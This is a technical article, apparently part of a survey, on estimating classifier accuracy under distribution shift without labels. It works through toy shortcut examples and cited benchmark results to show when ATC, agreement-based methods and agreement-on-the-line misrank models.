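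This can also put models in the wrong order. A model with $r=0.45$ would be right in 37% of these target cases, which is better than the mixed model. ATC still ranks the mixed model higher, because it estimates 55% accuracy for that model and 41.5% for the one with $r=0.45$. Both models put positive weight on the core feature, and the threshold works for both as long as only the shortcut correlation shifts.

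ATC also fails if the model gives the core feature no weight, because the logit then has the same size in every case and no threshold can separate conflicting cases from matching ones. If ties are broken at random so that 90% of source cases count as above the threshold, 90% of target cases do too. ATC then estimates target accuracy at 90%, when it is actually 10%.

In the noisy-label example, the colour and shape models are each equally confident in every case, so ATC repeats their source accuracies of 90% and 75%. The shape model's estimate happens to be right because shape is equally reliable on both datasets. Breaking ties at random stands in for the small, irrelevant differences in confidence that a real network would show. Without it, the closest available threshold would lie at or below every confidence, and ATC would give both models 100%.

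The combined model is a more serious problem for ATC because it also gives weight to shape. It is more confident when shape and colour agree, as they do in 70% of source cases. ATC sets its threshold so that 90% of source cases lie above it, which includes all the cases where shape and colour agree and two thirds of the rest. On the target, they agree in only 30% of cases, so ATC estimates the accuracy as 30% plus two thirds of 70%, or about 77%. The true accuracy is 10%. ATC also ranks both colour-following models above the shape model.

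The theorem doesn't apply here because shape doesn't determine the label. Shape disagrees with colour in a quarter of the cases where colour is right, and agrees with it in a quarter of the cases where colour is wrong. Low confidence is therefore no longer a reliable sign that the shortcut has failed. The combined model errs on every target case where colour is wrong, but its confidence falls below the threshold in only 25% of them.

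How often real data look like this depends partly on label noise. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (*Accuracy on the wrong line*, 2024) trained networks on coloured digits with different amounts of label noise until they fitted every training label. They then tested the networks on digits with clean labels and a weaker correlation between colour and label. Networks with higher source accuracy had higher target accuracy when there was little noise in the training labels, but lower target accuracy when there was more.

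Sanyal and colleagues found the same pattern in over 400 networks trained on satellite images, where the geographic region was the shortcut. With half of the labels subject to noise, source and target accuracy were inversely related among networks that fitted all the training data. The two rose together when there was no noise and, less closely, when the networks did not completely fit the noisy labels. They conclude that a spurious correlation alone isn't enough to reverse the order.

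Their explanation is that fitting wrong labels makes a network sensitive to irrelevant features. In the noisy-label example, the noise matters instead because it limits how well shape can predict the label.

### Why every method needs an assumption

ATC fails because, as Garg and colleagues show, no method can estimate an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on target data without an assumption that determines how labels depend on inputs in that data. Such an assumption makes it possible to compute the accuracy.

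Without the assumption, two different labellings of the target could both fit everything that is known. Wherever their label probabilities differ, a classifier could predict a label that is more probable under the second labelling than under the first. Its error would then be higher under the first labelling. The available data are the same in both cases, so any method would return the same estimate of its error for both and be wrong about at least one.

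The proposition concerns arbitrary classifiers. A particular model's accuracy might still be determined when the labels aren't, for example if the model is right equally often under both labellings on the inputs where they differ. Someone comparing many candidates can't count on this for all of them.

The right estimate also depends on which assumption holds. Garg and colleagues illustrate this with two overlapping bell curves, but a single yes-or-no symptom is enough to show it. Suppose half of the source patients are ill, and the symptom appears in 90% of ill patients and 30% of healthy ones. A model that diagnoses illness whenever the symptom appears is right for 80% of source patients. In the target data, 84% of patients have the symptom, up from 60% in the source data.

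One explanation is label shift, where more patients are ill but illness produces the symptom as often as before. For the symptom to reach 84%, 90% of the patients must be ill, and the model's accuracy is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 88%. Another explanation is covariate shift, where the symptom has become more common but patients with and without it are as likely to be ill as before. A patient with the symptom is then still ill with probability 75%, and a patient without it is healthy with probability 87.5%, so the accuracy is 0.84 × 0.75 + 0.16 × 0.875 = 77%. The unlabelled data are the same in both cases, but accuracy has risen under label shift and fallen under covariate shift.

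The standard method under covariate shift is importance weighting, which gives a labelled source example more weight if similar inputs are more common in the target. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that performance-estimation methods commonly assume a fixed relation between inputs and labels, and that research has mostly relied on strong assumptions about where the change originates.

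The assumption holds in the clean-label example because the core value always determines the label, so importance weighting over both features would be exact even when the core feature weakens and ATC fails. It does not hold in the noisy-label example. Weighting the source cases by how often shape and colour agree on the target would give the colour model 81% and the shape model 46%, again in the wrong order. The method is also hard to apply to images, where the weights depend on thousands of pixel values. Garg and colleagues instead computed weights from the model's confidence alone, and in their simulations the result depended heavily on how they divided the confidence scale into bins.

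*Characterizing Out-of-Distribution Error via Optimal Transport* (2023) instead assumes that each label is about as common in the target as in the source. If a model predicts a label much more or less often than the label occurs, some predictions must be wrong, and the mismatch gives a lower bound on the error. But a shortcut may not cause a mismatch. In both small examples, every model predicts each label half of the time on the target, and each label is correct half of the time, so the lower bound is zero even for models that are wrong in 90% of cases.

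Collecting more unlabelled data doesn't help either. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) studies prediction sets, which are lists of labels meant to contain the right one with a chosen probability. It notes that additional target inputs give a more precise picture of the input distribution, but don't show which of the compatible labellings is true. Guarantees without target labels are still possible under an assumption that links the two datasets, such as covariate shift or label shift.

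### How large the errors are on real data

ATC's assumption was good enough on many benchmarks as of 2022. Garg and colleagues measured the average gap between estimated and true accuracy over many target datasets. They first applied temperature scaling, which divides all logits by one constant chosen to make confidence match accuracy on source data. On natural variants of ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, ATC with negative entropy was off by 0.8 points, compared with 5.8 for difference of confidences and 6.0 for average confidence. On CivilComments, whose target sets are online comments that mention particular demographic groups, ATC was off by 7.1 points and difference of confidences by 11.0.

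ATC did much worse on subpopulations absent from training, such as a "dog" class tested on breeds the network had never seen. On four such benchmarks, its accuracy estimates were off by an average of 7 to 18 points, compared with 4 to 10 when the subpopulations were the same as in training. Difference of confidences was off by 21 to 29 points on the new subpopulations. On one of these benchmarks, fitting a regression on labelled shifts of the familiar subpopulations cut the error of difference of confidences from 24.4 to 13.3 points, which was still higher than ATC's 10.2 without regression.

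Guillory and colleagues had reported better results for difference of confidences on other data. Across natural variants of ImageNet, the plain formula was off by 7.2 points on average and the regression version by 5.0, compared with 9.2 for average confidence. Difference of confidences did worst on ImageNet-A, a set of unaltered photographs selected to make ImageNet classifiers fail, where confident errors were most common. There the regression version was off by 39 points and average confidence by 48, and the plain formula did no better than average confidence.

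These tests mostly check whether a method can track one model's accuracy across datasets, whereas model selection compares many models on one dataset. A 7-point error wouldn't matter if it were the same for every candidate, but it could change which model is selected if shortcut models were overestimated more than others, as in the noisy-label example.

A more recent refinement sets a separate threshold for each predicted class, so that the share of predictions above it equals the model's source accuracy on that class. *Estimating Model Performance under Domain Shifts with Class-Specific Confidence Scores* (2022) introduced the idea to address class imbalance, which tends to make models overconfident when they predict common classes and underconfident when they predict rare ones. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*,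 tested it on two imbalanced sets of small photographs and on skin lesions from seven datasets collected at other institutions. Across 197 shifts, it reduced ATC's average error from 4.4 to 3.5 points. On a harder test with only the two rarest classes in the target, the class-specific versions of the methods reduced the error from 27.0 to 21.7 points.

None of the benchmarks in that work was designed around a shortcut. Class-specific thresholds wouldn't help in either small example because both examples treat the two labels symmetrically, so both classes would get the same threshold and ATC's estimates wouldn't change. The relevant difference is between cases where the shortcut matches the label and cases where it doesn't, and each predicted class contains both. Setting separate thresholds for these two groups would require knowing the label of each target example.

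Li and colleagues say their method is meant for changes in how images are acquired, such as a new scanner, and assumes the two populations are similar. They suggest treating strong disagreement between different confidence scores as a sign of a more severe shift. But with two classes, entropy and maximum confidence always rank predictions in the same order, so ATC gives the same estimate with either and comparing them can't reveal a shift. Li and colleagues recommend labelling a small target sample if the relation between confidence and correctness may have changed. Even a very small sample would expose the colour model, which ATC estimates to be 90% accurate, because the model would get about nine out of ten labelled cases wrong.

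## Why do shortcut models agree with one another?

Researchers have used agreement to choose between two-class models for about two decades, according to *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2024). Comparing the predictions of several models on target data needs no labels. Agreement is informative if models seldom make the same mistake. Models that have learned the same shortcut make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right.

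### What disagreement proves

In a two-class problem, two models disagree exactly when one is right and the other is wrong. Let $e$ and $e'$ be their error rates on the target data, and let $e_{\text{both}}$ be the share of target examples that both get wrong. One model alone is wrong on $e-e_{\text{both}}$ of the examples and the other alone on $e'-e_{\text{both}}$, so

$$\mathrm{Dis}_T(f,f')=e+e'-2\,e_{\text{both}}.$$

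If two models disagree on 30% of the examples, their error rates add up to at least 30%, so at least one has an error rate of 15% or more. Agreement gives no such bound, because two models that always agree have $e=e'=e_{\text{both}}$, which makes the right-hand side zero whether they are always right or always wrong.

The clean-label models show both cases on target data:

| Pair | Error rates | Both wrong | Disagreement |
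|---|---|---|---|
| core and mixed | 0% and 45% | 0% | 45% |
| core and shortcut | 0% and 90% | 0% | 90% |
| mixed and shortcut | 45% and 90% | 45% | 45% |
| two shortcut models | 90% and 90% | 90% | 0% |

The pair that disagrees most includes the best model, while the two worst models never disagree. With more than two classes, two models can also disagree by giving different wrong answers to the same input, but at least one of them must still be wrong wherever they disagree.

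### The generalization disagreement equality

Two networks with the same error rate $\varepsilon$ can disagree on any fraction of the examples from 0 to $2\varepsilon$. In *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) found that the disagreement is usually close to $\varepsilon$, and called this the generalization disagreement equality. They trained pairs of networks with the same architecture on the same images, changing only the random starting weights or the order of the images. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, networks trained on 10,000 images had an average error of 33.7%, and two networks with different starting weights disagreed on 30.7% of the test images. When the networks also saw different training images, the error was 33.6% and the disagreement 34.8%.

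The disagreement also followed small changes in error between training settings. Its correlation with the error, measured by R² (1 for a perfect straight line) and by Kendall's rank correlation, was generally above 0.85. But the figures fell to around 0.7 and 0.6 when the comparison included only networks trained with altered copies of the images, or only networks trained without them. Similar candidates are therefore harder to rank than one would expect from the overall correlations.

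In a two-class problem, if two models both have error rate $\varepsilon$ and their disagreement is also $\varepsilon$, the identity gives $e_{\text{both}}=\varepsilon/2$. Each model then shares exactly half of its errors with the other, whereas two shortcut models share all of their errors.

Jiang and colleagues prove that the equality holds, on average over training runs, if the collection of runs is calibrated on the data in question. To check this, take all inputs for which a share $q$ of the runs predicts a given label. The collection is calibrated if that label is right for a share $q$ of those inputs, for every $q$ and every label. The proof is short for two labels, A and B. Among inputs where a share $q$ of the runs predicts A, two random runs disagree with probability

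$$q(1-q)+(1-q)q=2q(1-q).$$

Calibration means that A is the true label for a share $q$ of these inputs, and a random run is wrong on those with probability $1-q$. B is the true label for the rest, and a random run is wrong on those with probability $q$. The average error is again $2q(1-q)$. This holds for every $q$, so it holds for the whole dataset. Jiang and colleagues also show that a weaker condition, calibration averaged over the labels, is enough, and that the gap between error and disagreement can't exceed the calibration error.

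The condition can nearly hold on source data and fail completely on target data. Suppose three quarters of training runs in the noisy-label example produce the colour model and the rest produce the shape model. When colour and shape conflict on source data, three quarters of the runs predict the label that colour indicates, and that label is right 75% of the time. When colour and shape agree, every run predicts the same label, which is right 96.4% of the time. The runs are therefore almost calibrated, and two random runs disagree on 11% of source cases, compared with an average error of 14%.

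On the target, the same three quarters of runs still predict colour's label in a conflict, but that label is right only 3.6% of the time. Disagreement rises to 26% because conflicts are more common, and the average error rises to 74%. Someone using the equality would notice a change, but would estimate an average accuracy of 74% when it is really 26%.

If every run learned the shortcut, disagreement between runs would not reveal it. In the clean-label example, two shortcut models agree on every case, so the equality estimates their accuracy at 100% on both datasets. Their real accuracy is 90% on the source and 10% on the target.

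### Kirsch and Gal's criticism

*A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"* (Kirsch and Gal, 2022) argues that the explanation is circular. To know that disagreement equals error on a new dataset, one must know that the runs are calibrated there, and checking this requires the labels that the method was supposed to avoid. With those labels, one could measure the error directly. Jiang and colleagues added this caveat to the final version of their paper after reading a draft of the criticism.

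Their rewriting of the theory also shows how closely agreement is related to confidence. If $p_k(x)$ is the share of runs that predict label $k$ for input $x$, the expected disagreement between two runs is

$$1-\frac{1}{n_T}\sum_{x\in T}\sum_k p_k(x)^2.$$

This formula uses predictions but no true labels. It gives the error that the collection of runs would have if its predicted probabilities were correct. Average confidence is the same sort of quantity for a single model, so a misleading shortcut makes both unreliable. Training a second copy of a model shows whether the first copy's answers depended on chance, but it doesn't expose a shortcut that every copy learns.

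Kirsch and Gal also tested the calibration of 25 networks trained on CIFAR-10. All three of their measures of calibration error got worse as they included test examples with more disagreement, and were worse again on CINIC-10, which adds shrunken ImageNet photographs of the same classes. So the calibration condition holds least well where disagreement is high, which is where one would most want to rely on it. However, the actual gap between error and disagreement levelled off, and error rose almost linearly with disagreement. Disagreement can therefore track error better than the calibration theory explains, at least on ordinary photographs.

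Jiang and colleagues' results under distribution shift are similarly mixed. They trained networks on one style of image from PACS, which has photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same seven classes, and tested them on the others. With networks pretrained on ImageNet, disagreement roughly matched error for all but three combinations: photographs to cartoons, photographs to sketches and sketches to photographs. They had expected pretrained networks to disagree too rarely because they shared strong preferences for certain features, but disagreement often matched error more closely for pretrained networks than for networks trained from scratch. However, a change of style differs from a reversed shortcut because it changes how the classes look without making a feature point to the wrong class.

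### Scoring ten models by their agreement

Suppose the clean-label task has ten candidates, nine shortcut models and one core model, and each is scored by its mean agreement with the other nine on target data. A shortcut model agrees with the eight other shortcut models on every case and with the core model on 10% of cases, so its score is (8 × 100% + 10%) / 9 = 90%. The core model agrees with each of the others on 10% of cases, so its score is 10%.

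| Model | Mean target agreement | True target accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| each of nine shortcut models | 90% | 10% |
| core | 10% | 100% |

The agreement score is highest for the nine worst models. Measuring agreement on the source data instead wouldn't help, because a shortcut model's mean agreement there is 98.9%, compared with 90% for the core model. Showing that the core model is more accurate requires source labels.

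The outcome depends only on which type of model is more common. If $k$ of the $n$ candidates are shortcut models and the rest are core models, a shortcut model's score exceeds a core model's by

$$\frac{0.9\,(2k-n)}{n-1}.$$

This is positive when shortcut models are in the majority, zero when there are equally many of each kind, and negative otherwise. Mean agreement therefore favors whichever kind of model is more common, and adding more candidates trained in the same way only makes the majority larger. Some methods instead train a second model to disagree with the first. Shared errors could cause the same problem when language models check one another's answers.

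### Why models learn the same features

Shortcut models would be less of a problem if different runs learned different shortcuts. Jiang, Baek and Kolter (2023), in *On the Joint Interaction of Models, Data, and Features*, studied which features separate runs share. They trained 20 networks on random subsets of 45,000 CIFAR-10 images, and the networks averaged 84.5% accuracy. They defined each network's features as the 50 directions in which the activations of its last hidden layer varied most. They then grouped strongly correlated features from different networks, which gave 680 groups.

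A few features appeared in many images, while many others appeared in only a few. The more images contained a feature, the more networks had learned it. Networks that shared more features tended to make more of the same mistakes, but the overlap in mistakes varied widely between networks that shared few features.

Their theory reduces this to two types of feature, dominant (common) and rare, for a problem with two classes. An input contains either a few dominant features or a larger number of rare ones. A share $p_d$ of inputs is of the dominant type and $p_r=1-p_d$ of the rare type. Each class has $t_d$ dominant features, of which a dominant input contains $n_d$ and a model learns $c_d$. The numbers $t_r$, $n_r$ and $c_r$ describe rare features in the same way. A model classifies an input correctly if it has learned at least one of the input's features, and guesses otherwise. The probability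 that it has learned none of the features in a dominant input is

$$m_d=\binom{t_d-c_d}{n_d}\Big/\binom{t_d}{n_d},$$

and $m_r$ is the same expression for rare inputs. Since a guess is right half of the time, the expected accuracy is

$$\mathrm{Acc}=1-\tfrac12\,(p_d\,m_d+p_r\,m_r).$$

The expected agreement of two models is

$$\mathrm{Agr}=\frac12+\frac12\,q_1+\sum_{k\ge1}\Big(\zeta(k)-\frac12\Big)\,q_2(k).$$

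Here $q_1$ is the probability that both models recognise the input, and $q_2(k)$ is the probability that neither does and they share $k$ features. $\zeta(k)$ is the probability that two such models guess the same label. The simulations use $\zeta(k) = 0.9$ whenever the models share any feature, whereas independent guessers would agree half of the time.

With the starting values of those simulations (70% dominant inputs, 20 dominant features and 180 rare ones per class), a model is right on 96% of dominant inputs and 58% of rare ones, or about 84% overall. Two models agree on about 88% of inputs. Agreement is higher than accuracy mainly because the models' guesses usually match on rare inputs that neither recognises.

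A shortcut such as the water behind a waterbird behaves like a dominant feature, since it appears in most training images of its class and most runs will learn it. But the theory assumes that an input contains only features of its true class, so recognising a feature always leads to the right answer. This excludes the most important case here, such as a waterbird in a forest, where the background is a dominant feature of the wrong class. If the theory allowed such inputs, two models that had both learned the background would agree on the wrong label without guessing, and agreement would exceed accuracy by far more than four points.

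The theory made two predictions that its creators tested. The first was that merging the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two, three or five larger ones would leave the gap between agreement and accuracy about the same, and it stayed at 4 to 5 points. The second was that changing the balance of rare and dominant features would alter the gap. To vary the balance, they sorted the images by how blue they were, split them into five equal sets, and trained and tested networks within each set. The gap ranged from 5 to 10 points, with agreement always above accuracy. The effect was modest, but it appeared without any shift between training and test data.

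### Agreement-on-the-line

Agreement-on-the-line uses agreement between models only to learn how source performance translates into target performance. It then applies the resulting line to each model's source accuracy, so it doesn't treat agreement as accuracy. Baek and colleagues tested it with at least 150 networks for most shifts and 50 pretrained networks for the ImageNet test. The networks included many convolutional architectures as well as vision transformers, so they were much more varied than repeated runs of one network.

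| Target data | Slope, accuracy | Slope, agreement | R², accuracy | R², agreement | Average error of estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 (new test photographs) | 0.842 | 0.857 | 0.999 | 0.997 | 1.1 points |
| CIFAR-10.2 (new test photographs) | 0.768 | 0.839 | 0.999 | 0.996 | 3.9 points |
| ImageNetV2 (new test photographs) | 0.946 | 0.972 | 0.997 | 0.993 | 2.1 points |
| fMoW (satellite images) | 0.952 | 0.954 | 0.998 | 0.995 | 1.3 points |
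| iWildCam (wildlife cameras) | 0.700 | 0.411 | 0.738 | 0.424 | 5.0 points |
| Camelyon17 (cancer tissue) | 0.373 | 0.381 | 0.263 | 0.226 | 5.5 points |

Where the linear fits were strong, the estimates were usually within about 2 points of the true accuracy. The exception was CIFAR-10.2, the only one of six such datasets on which the slopes for accuracy and agreement differed by a statistically significant amount. On Camelyon17, a user could have seen from the poor fit of the agreements that source accuracy explains little of the target accuracy. Even so, the estimates were better than ATC's, which were off by 11.9 points.

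The match between the accuracy line and the agreement line is an empirical finding about neural networks. With other types of model, such as random forests, the agreements often formed a line, but its slope and intercept were different. *Test-Time Adaptation Induces Stronger Accuracy and Agreement-on-the-Line* (Kim, Sun and colleagues, 2023) cites a theoretical analysis of one simple model in which the agreement line has the right slope but the wrong intercept. That would bias every estimate without changing the order of the models.

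They also restate a condition under which the accuracies must form a line. Suppose the inputs with label $y$ follow a bell curve with mean $y\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ on the source, and a bell curve with mean $\alpha y\mu$ and covariance $\gamma^2\Sigma$ on the target, where $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ are positive. A linear classifier with weights $\theta$ then satisfies

$$\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{Acc}_S)=\frac{\theta\cdot\mu}{\sqrt{\theta\cdot\Sigma\theta}},\qquad \Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{Acc}_T)=\frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{Acc}_S).$$

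All linear classifiers lie on one line when the shift stretches or shrinks the class means without changing their direction. This condition is sufficient but not necessary. A correlation shift violates it by changing the direction of the means, so a line may still appear but is not guaranteed. In both small examples, the average shortcut value for label +1 is 0.8 on the source and −0.8 on the target, while the average core value stays the same.

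Kim and colleagues found that test-time adaptation can restore a missing linear trend between source and target results. On Camelyon17, adapting networks by lowering the entropy of their predictions raised the trend's R² from 0.33 to 0.97 for accuracy and from 0.15 to 0.97 for agreement. On CIFAR-10 images with random noise added, it cut the average error of the accuracy estimates from 12.0 points to 2.3. After adaptation, the class means in the last hidden layer pointed in almost the same direction on source and target data, which fits the condition above.

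The nine shifts tested include image corruptions, new test photographs and changes such as a new hospital, but none deliberately reverses a shortcut. Where the linear fit was already strong, it stayed strong whether adaptation raised or lowered target accuracy, so a good fit after adaptation doesn't show that adaptation helped. This matters for shortcuts because updates on low-entropy examples can lower worst-group accuracy.

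### When the line finds the right model

In the clean-label example, any two models disagree only where the shortcut conflicts with the label, and every error occurs there too. Conflicts are nine times as common on the target as on the source, so errors and disagreements both become nine times as common. The core, mixed and shortcut models form three pairs. Two of these pairs agree on 95% of source cases and 55% of target cases, and the other agrees on 90% and 10%. The line through these points is

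$$\widehat{\mathrm{Acc}}_T=9\,\mathrm{Acc}_S-8.$$

For source accuracies of 100%, 95% and 90%, it gives target accuracies of 100%, 55% and 10%, all correct. The stretched scale that Baek and colleagues use gives the same target accuracies for these three models. With a larger range of models, the points would form a curve on that scale, but the curve would be the same for agreement and accuracy.

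The line also works for the ten candidates that mean agreement ranked in the wrong order. Any two shortcut models agree on 100% of both datasets, while a shortcut model and the core model agree on 90% of one dataset and 10% of the other. These pairs give two points, and on the plain scale the line through them is the same as the one above, so it ranks the core model first. One core model in the pool is therefore enough to estimate how steeply performance falls.

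Without the core model, every pair of the remaining nine models agrees on all source and target cases, so all the pairs fall on a single point. A line through that point with a slope of 1 would put the shortcut models' accuracy at 90%, while a slope of 9 would put it at 10%. The agreements alone can't determine which slope is right.

Large pretrained models can come close to this situation. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) compared three ways of varying models that were lightly trained for a new task from the same pretrained weights: random starting weights for the final layer, different orders of the training data, and different subsets of it. Only random starting weights for the final layer reliably gave an agreement line that matched the accuracy line. With the other two, pairs of models agreed nearly as often on target data as on source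 data, even though their accuracy had fallen.

The resulting errors were much larger for the image model CLIP, whose estimates on corrupted CIFAR-10 images were off by 15% of the true value with random final layers, 37% with different data orders and 36% with different subsets. For a language model judging whether one sentence follows from another, the corresponding errors were 12%, 15% and 16%. On Camelyon17, neither the accuracies nor the agreements formed a line, even with random final layers. The proposed explanation is that light training leaves the models close to their shared starting point, so their mistakes on target data remain correlated. A shortcut would correlate mistakes in the same way, but changing the final layer might not remove it, because the shortcut may be in the pretrained features or in the labelled data that all the runs use.

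### When the line points the wrong way

The method still gives misleading results in the noisy-label example, even though the pool is varied. The colour and combined models always give the same prediction on both datasets. Each agrees with the shape model on 70% of source cases and 30% of target cases. Disagreement with the shape model therefore grows by a factor of 70/30, and the method uses the line to estimate that errors grow by the same factor. The colour model's 10% source error becomes an estimated 23% on the target, and the shape model's 25% becomes 58%.

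| Model | Source accuracy | Estimate from the line | True target accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| colour, combined | 90% | 77% | 10% |
| shape | 75% | 42% | 75% |

The agreement rates correctly show that colour and shape conflict more often on the target, but not which of them is right when they conflict. This didn't matter in the clean-label example, because each model was right in the same share of conflicts on both datasets. In the noisy-label example, the colour model was right in 75% of conflicts on the source and 3.6% on the target. For the alternative target in the first section, where colour stayed reliable and shape did not, the same estimates would have ranked the models correctly.

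The method's warning does not appear here. The stretched scale can't represent an agreement of 100%, so to show this there, we replace the combined model with one that follows colour in a random half of the conflicts and shape in the other half. The three pairs of models then give only two distinct points, so the line fits perfectly, and the method estimates target accuracies of 79% for the colour model and 40% for the shape model. On the plain scale, the true accuracies also form a perfect line, but it slopes downwards. The colour, mixed and shape models have source accuracies of 90%, 82.5% and 75%, and target accuracies of 10%, 42.5% and 75%.

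If the agreements form a line, Baek and colleagues advise picking the model with the highest source accuracy, because a rising line ranks models by their source accuracy. In the noisy-label example, that is the colour model.

Their more accurate version of the method, which produced the errors in the table above, also uses each model's own agreements. For every pair, it sets the average of the two unknown target accuracies, on the stretched scale, equal to

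$$\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{Agr}_T)+a\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{Acc}_S(f))+\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{Acc}_S(f'))}{2}-\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{Agr}_S)\right),$$

and then finds the accuracies that fit all the pairs best, which requires at least three models. This version can depart from the source order, but only because of pairs that lie off the line. When every pair lies exactly on it, as in both small examples, the two versions give identical estimates.

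Target accuracy also falls as source accuracy rises among some trained models, such as those that Sanyal and colleagues trained until the models fitted noisy labels. Baek and colleagues mention earlier reports of such negative correlations and leave them for future study. Their evidence that agreement lines match accuracy lines therefore comes from datasets where models with higher source accuracy generally also had higher target accuracy.

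## How do the scores perform on worst-group and correlation-shift benchmarks?

The small examples show how the scores can fail, but not how often they fail on real data. The most direct evidence comes from ODP-Bench (Yu et al., October 2025), which measured the rank correlation between each of ten label-free scores and the models' true accuracy on each of 29 target datasets. Earlier papers had often compared only models with the same architecture, where most correlations were above 0.95. ODP-Bench mixed architectures because a person choosing from available models would usually have several architectures to choose from.

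The table gives the results for three scores. The agreement column refers to agreement-on-the-line.

| Target data | Type of shift | Models | ATC | Difference of confidences | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | artificial image corruption | 57 | 0.951 | 0.884 | 0.991 |
| NICO++ | new backgrounds | 90 | 0.970 | 0.742 | 0.932 |
| CivilComments | demographic groups | 30 | 0.806 | −0.096 | 0.818 |
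| Waterbirds | waterbirds on land only | 30 | 0.219 | 0.825 | 0.473 |
| CelebA | blond men only | 30 | 0.392 | 0.369 | 0.162 |
| CheXpert | ill women only | 30 | 0.052 | −0.752 | −0.530 |

Yu and colleagues call a score effective on a dataset if its rank correlation exceeds 0.7. Nine of the ten scores are effective on CIFAR-10-C, but only one is effective on Waterbirds, one on CheXpert and none on CelebA. These last three datasets have the lowest average correlations of all 29. Yu and colleagues suggest that overconfidence is the cause, since models with standard training tend to label blond men "not blond" with high confidence. Neighbourhood invariance had a correlation of −0.786 on CheXpert. A shortcut model can label slightly altered copies of an image very consistently, because small alterations usually leave the shortcut in place.

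ATC and agreement did well on CivilComments, but the target there is the whole standard test set of 133,782 comments, and a group on which the models fail is only part of it. Each of the other three targets consists entirely of one such group.

Difference of confidences did well on Waterbirds and very badly on CheXpert, and the clean-label example suggests how both could happen. Yu and colleagues describe their version as only the change in average confidence between the two datasets. In the clean-label example, the drop in average confidence grows from 0 to 11 points as the shortcut's weight $r$ rises from 0 to 0.6, and then shrinks again. The score would therefore rank models with $r$ between 0.1 and 0.6 correctly, and models with $r$ between 0.6 and 1.1 in exactly the reverse order. The networks that Sagawa and colleagues trained on Waterbirds got 60% of the worst group right, which corresponds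 to $r=0.5$. A pool of models that got most of the group wrong would be more like the models with $r$ above 0.6. This is only a possible explanation, because real networks use many features.

### Targets with only one label

Each of the three worst-group targets contains a single label. This alone distorts any score that compares label proportions, such as the two optimal-transport scores in ODP-Bench. Their correlations with true accuracy are −0.960 and −0.883 on Waterbirds, −0.922 and −0.825 on CelebA, and −0.786 and −0.853 on CheXpert.

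The Waterbirds dataset illustrates the reason. Waterbirds make up about 23% of the training images, but every target image shows a waterbird, so a model's accuracy is the share of target images that it calls waterbirds. Suppose a score estimates accuracy as 100% minus the absolute difference between this share and 23%. A model with 30% accuracy then gets an estimate of 93%, and a model with 90% accuracy gets an estimate of 33%. Above 23% accuracy, the estimate always falls as accuracy rises. The actual scores use predicted probabilities instead of label counts, but they also assume that label proportions stay about the same. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that it might be unfair to test the scores on data that violate this assumption.

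Two other scores, the nuclear norm and the dispersion score, also depend on how a model's predictions are spread over the classes. Their correlations are all positive, from 0.327 to 0.782, and the dispersion score is the effective one on CheXpert. One might expect both scores to fail too, because a perfect model would put every target image in one class. One possible reason they don't is that a model with less than 50% accuracy on a one-label target spreads its predictions more evenly as it gets more of them right.

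The two optimal-transport scores explain only part of the failure. Meta-distribution energy, another of the ten, also distorts the averages. Its correlation is negative on 23 of the 29 datasets, including the easy ones, so its sign seems to be reversed. The other seven scores have an average correlation of 0.90 on CIFAR-10-C, 0.34 on Waterbirds, 0.36 on CelebA and −0.20 on CheXpert.

Yu and colleagues also tested whether a one-label target is enough to make a score fail. They ranked the models separately on each of the seven classes of PACS. For this they chose five scores that don't need varied labels:

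| Score | Lowest correlation for any class | Highest correlation for any class |
|---|---|---|
| ATC | 0.737 | 0.878 |
| Difference of confidences | 0.671 | 0.829 |
| Neighbourhood invariance | 0.760 | 0.851 |
| Matrix norm | 0.277 | 0.511 |
| Agreement | 0.677 | 0.916 |

Four of the five scores worked well on nearly every class. The fifth, the matrix norm, which measures the size of the model's outputs, was weak, but it was also fairly weak on PACS as a whole (0.489). So having only one label doesn't by itself make ATC, difference of confidences, neighbourhood invariance or agreement fail. Yu and colleagues conclude that spurious correlations play a key role in the failures on the worst-group datasets.

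The test supports that conclusion but doesn't isolate the effect of the shortcut, because PACS also differs from the worst-group datasets in other ways. Its classes are ordinary categories, whereas the worst groups were chosen because earlier models had failed on them. It also has seven classes instead of two. If the 642 Waterbirds images had all been labeled "landbird", every label-free score would be the same, but a model with accuracy $a$ would have accuracy $1-a$, so every rank correlation would change sign. With two classes and one target label, a score can rank the models correctly only if it rises with the share of images they assign to that label. With seven classes, a model can be wrong in six ways, and swapping labels doesn't simply reverse the order.

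A closer comparison would use one label from a two-class dataset without a strong shortcut. It would show how much of the drop comes from the form of the target and how much from the shortcut.

### What the pool of models leaves out

Yu and colleagues trained 30 models for each worst-group dataset. They started a convolutional network (ResNet-50) and a vision transformer (ViT-B/16) from three kinds of pretrained weights and trained each combination with five random seeds. The correlations therefore mostly compare six kinds of model. If seeds made no difference, each correlation would rest on six items, and two unrelated rankings of six items have a correlation of about 0.83 or higher roughly 3% of the time. Ten scores on three datasets give 30 correlations, so one as high as the 0.825 for difference of confidences on Waterbirds could easily be chance. The CelebA target has only 180 images,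 so a single image changes a model's accuracy by more than half a percentage point, and models of similar quality may be ordered partly at random.

A bigger limitation for model selection is that all of these models were trained with standard methods, which tend to produce shortcut models on these datasets. The benchmark therefore tests whether a score can distinguish somewhat better shortcut models from somewhat worse ones, but not whether it would find a robust model among them.

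Much better models exist, such as the Waterbirds networks that Sagawa and colleagues trained on group labels. *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) reports target accuracies 38.9 points above standard training on Waterbirds and 49.5 points above it on CelebA, with a method that trains on labelled data from several sources and a small amount of unlabelled target data. Some competing methods did worse than standard training. The paper notes that methods that train on a model's own predicted labels for the target are vulnerable, because a shortcut makes those labels wrong and training spreads the errors.

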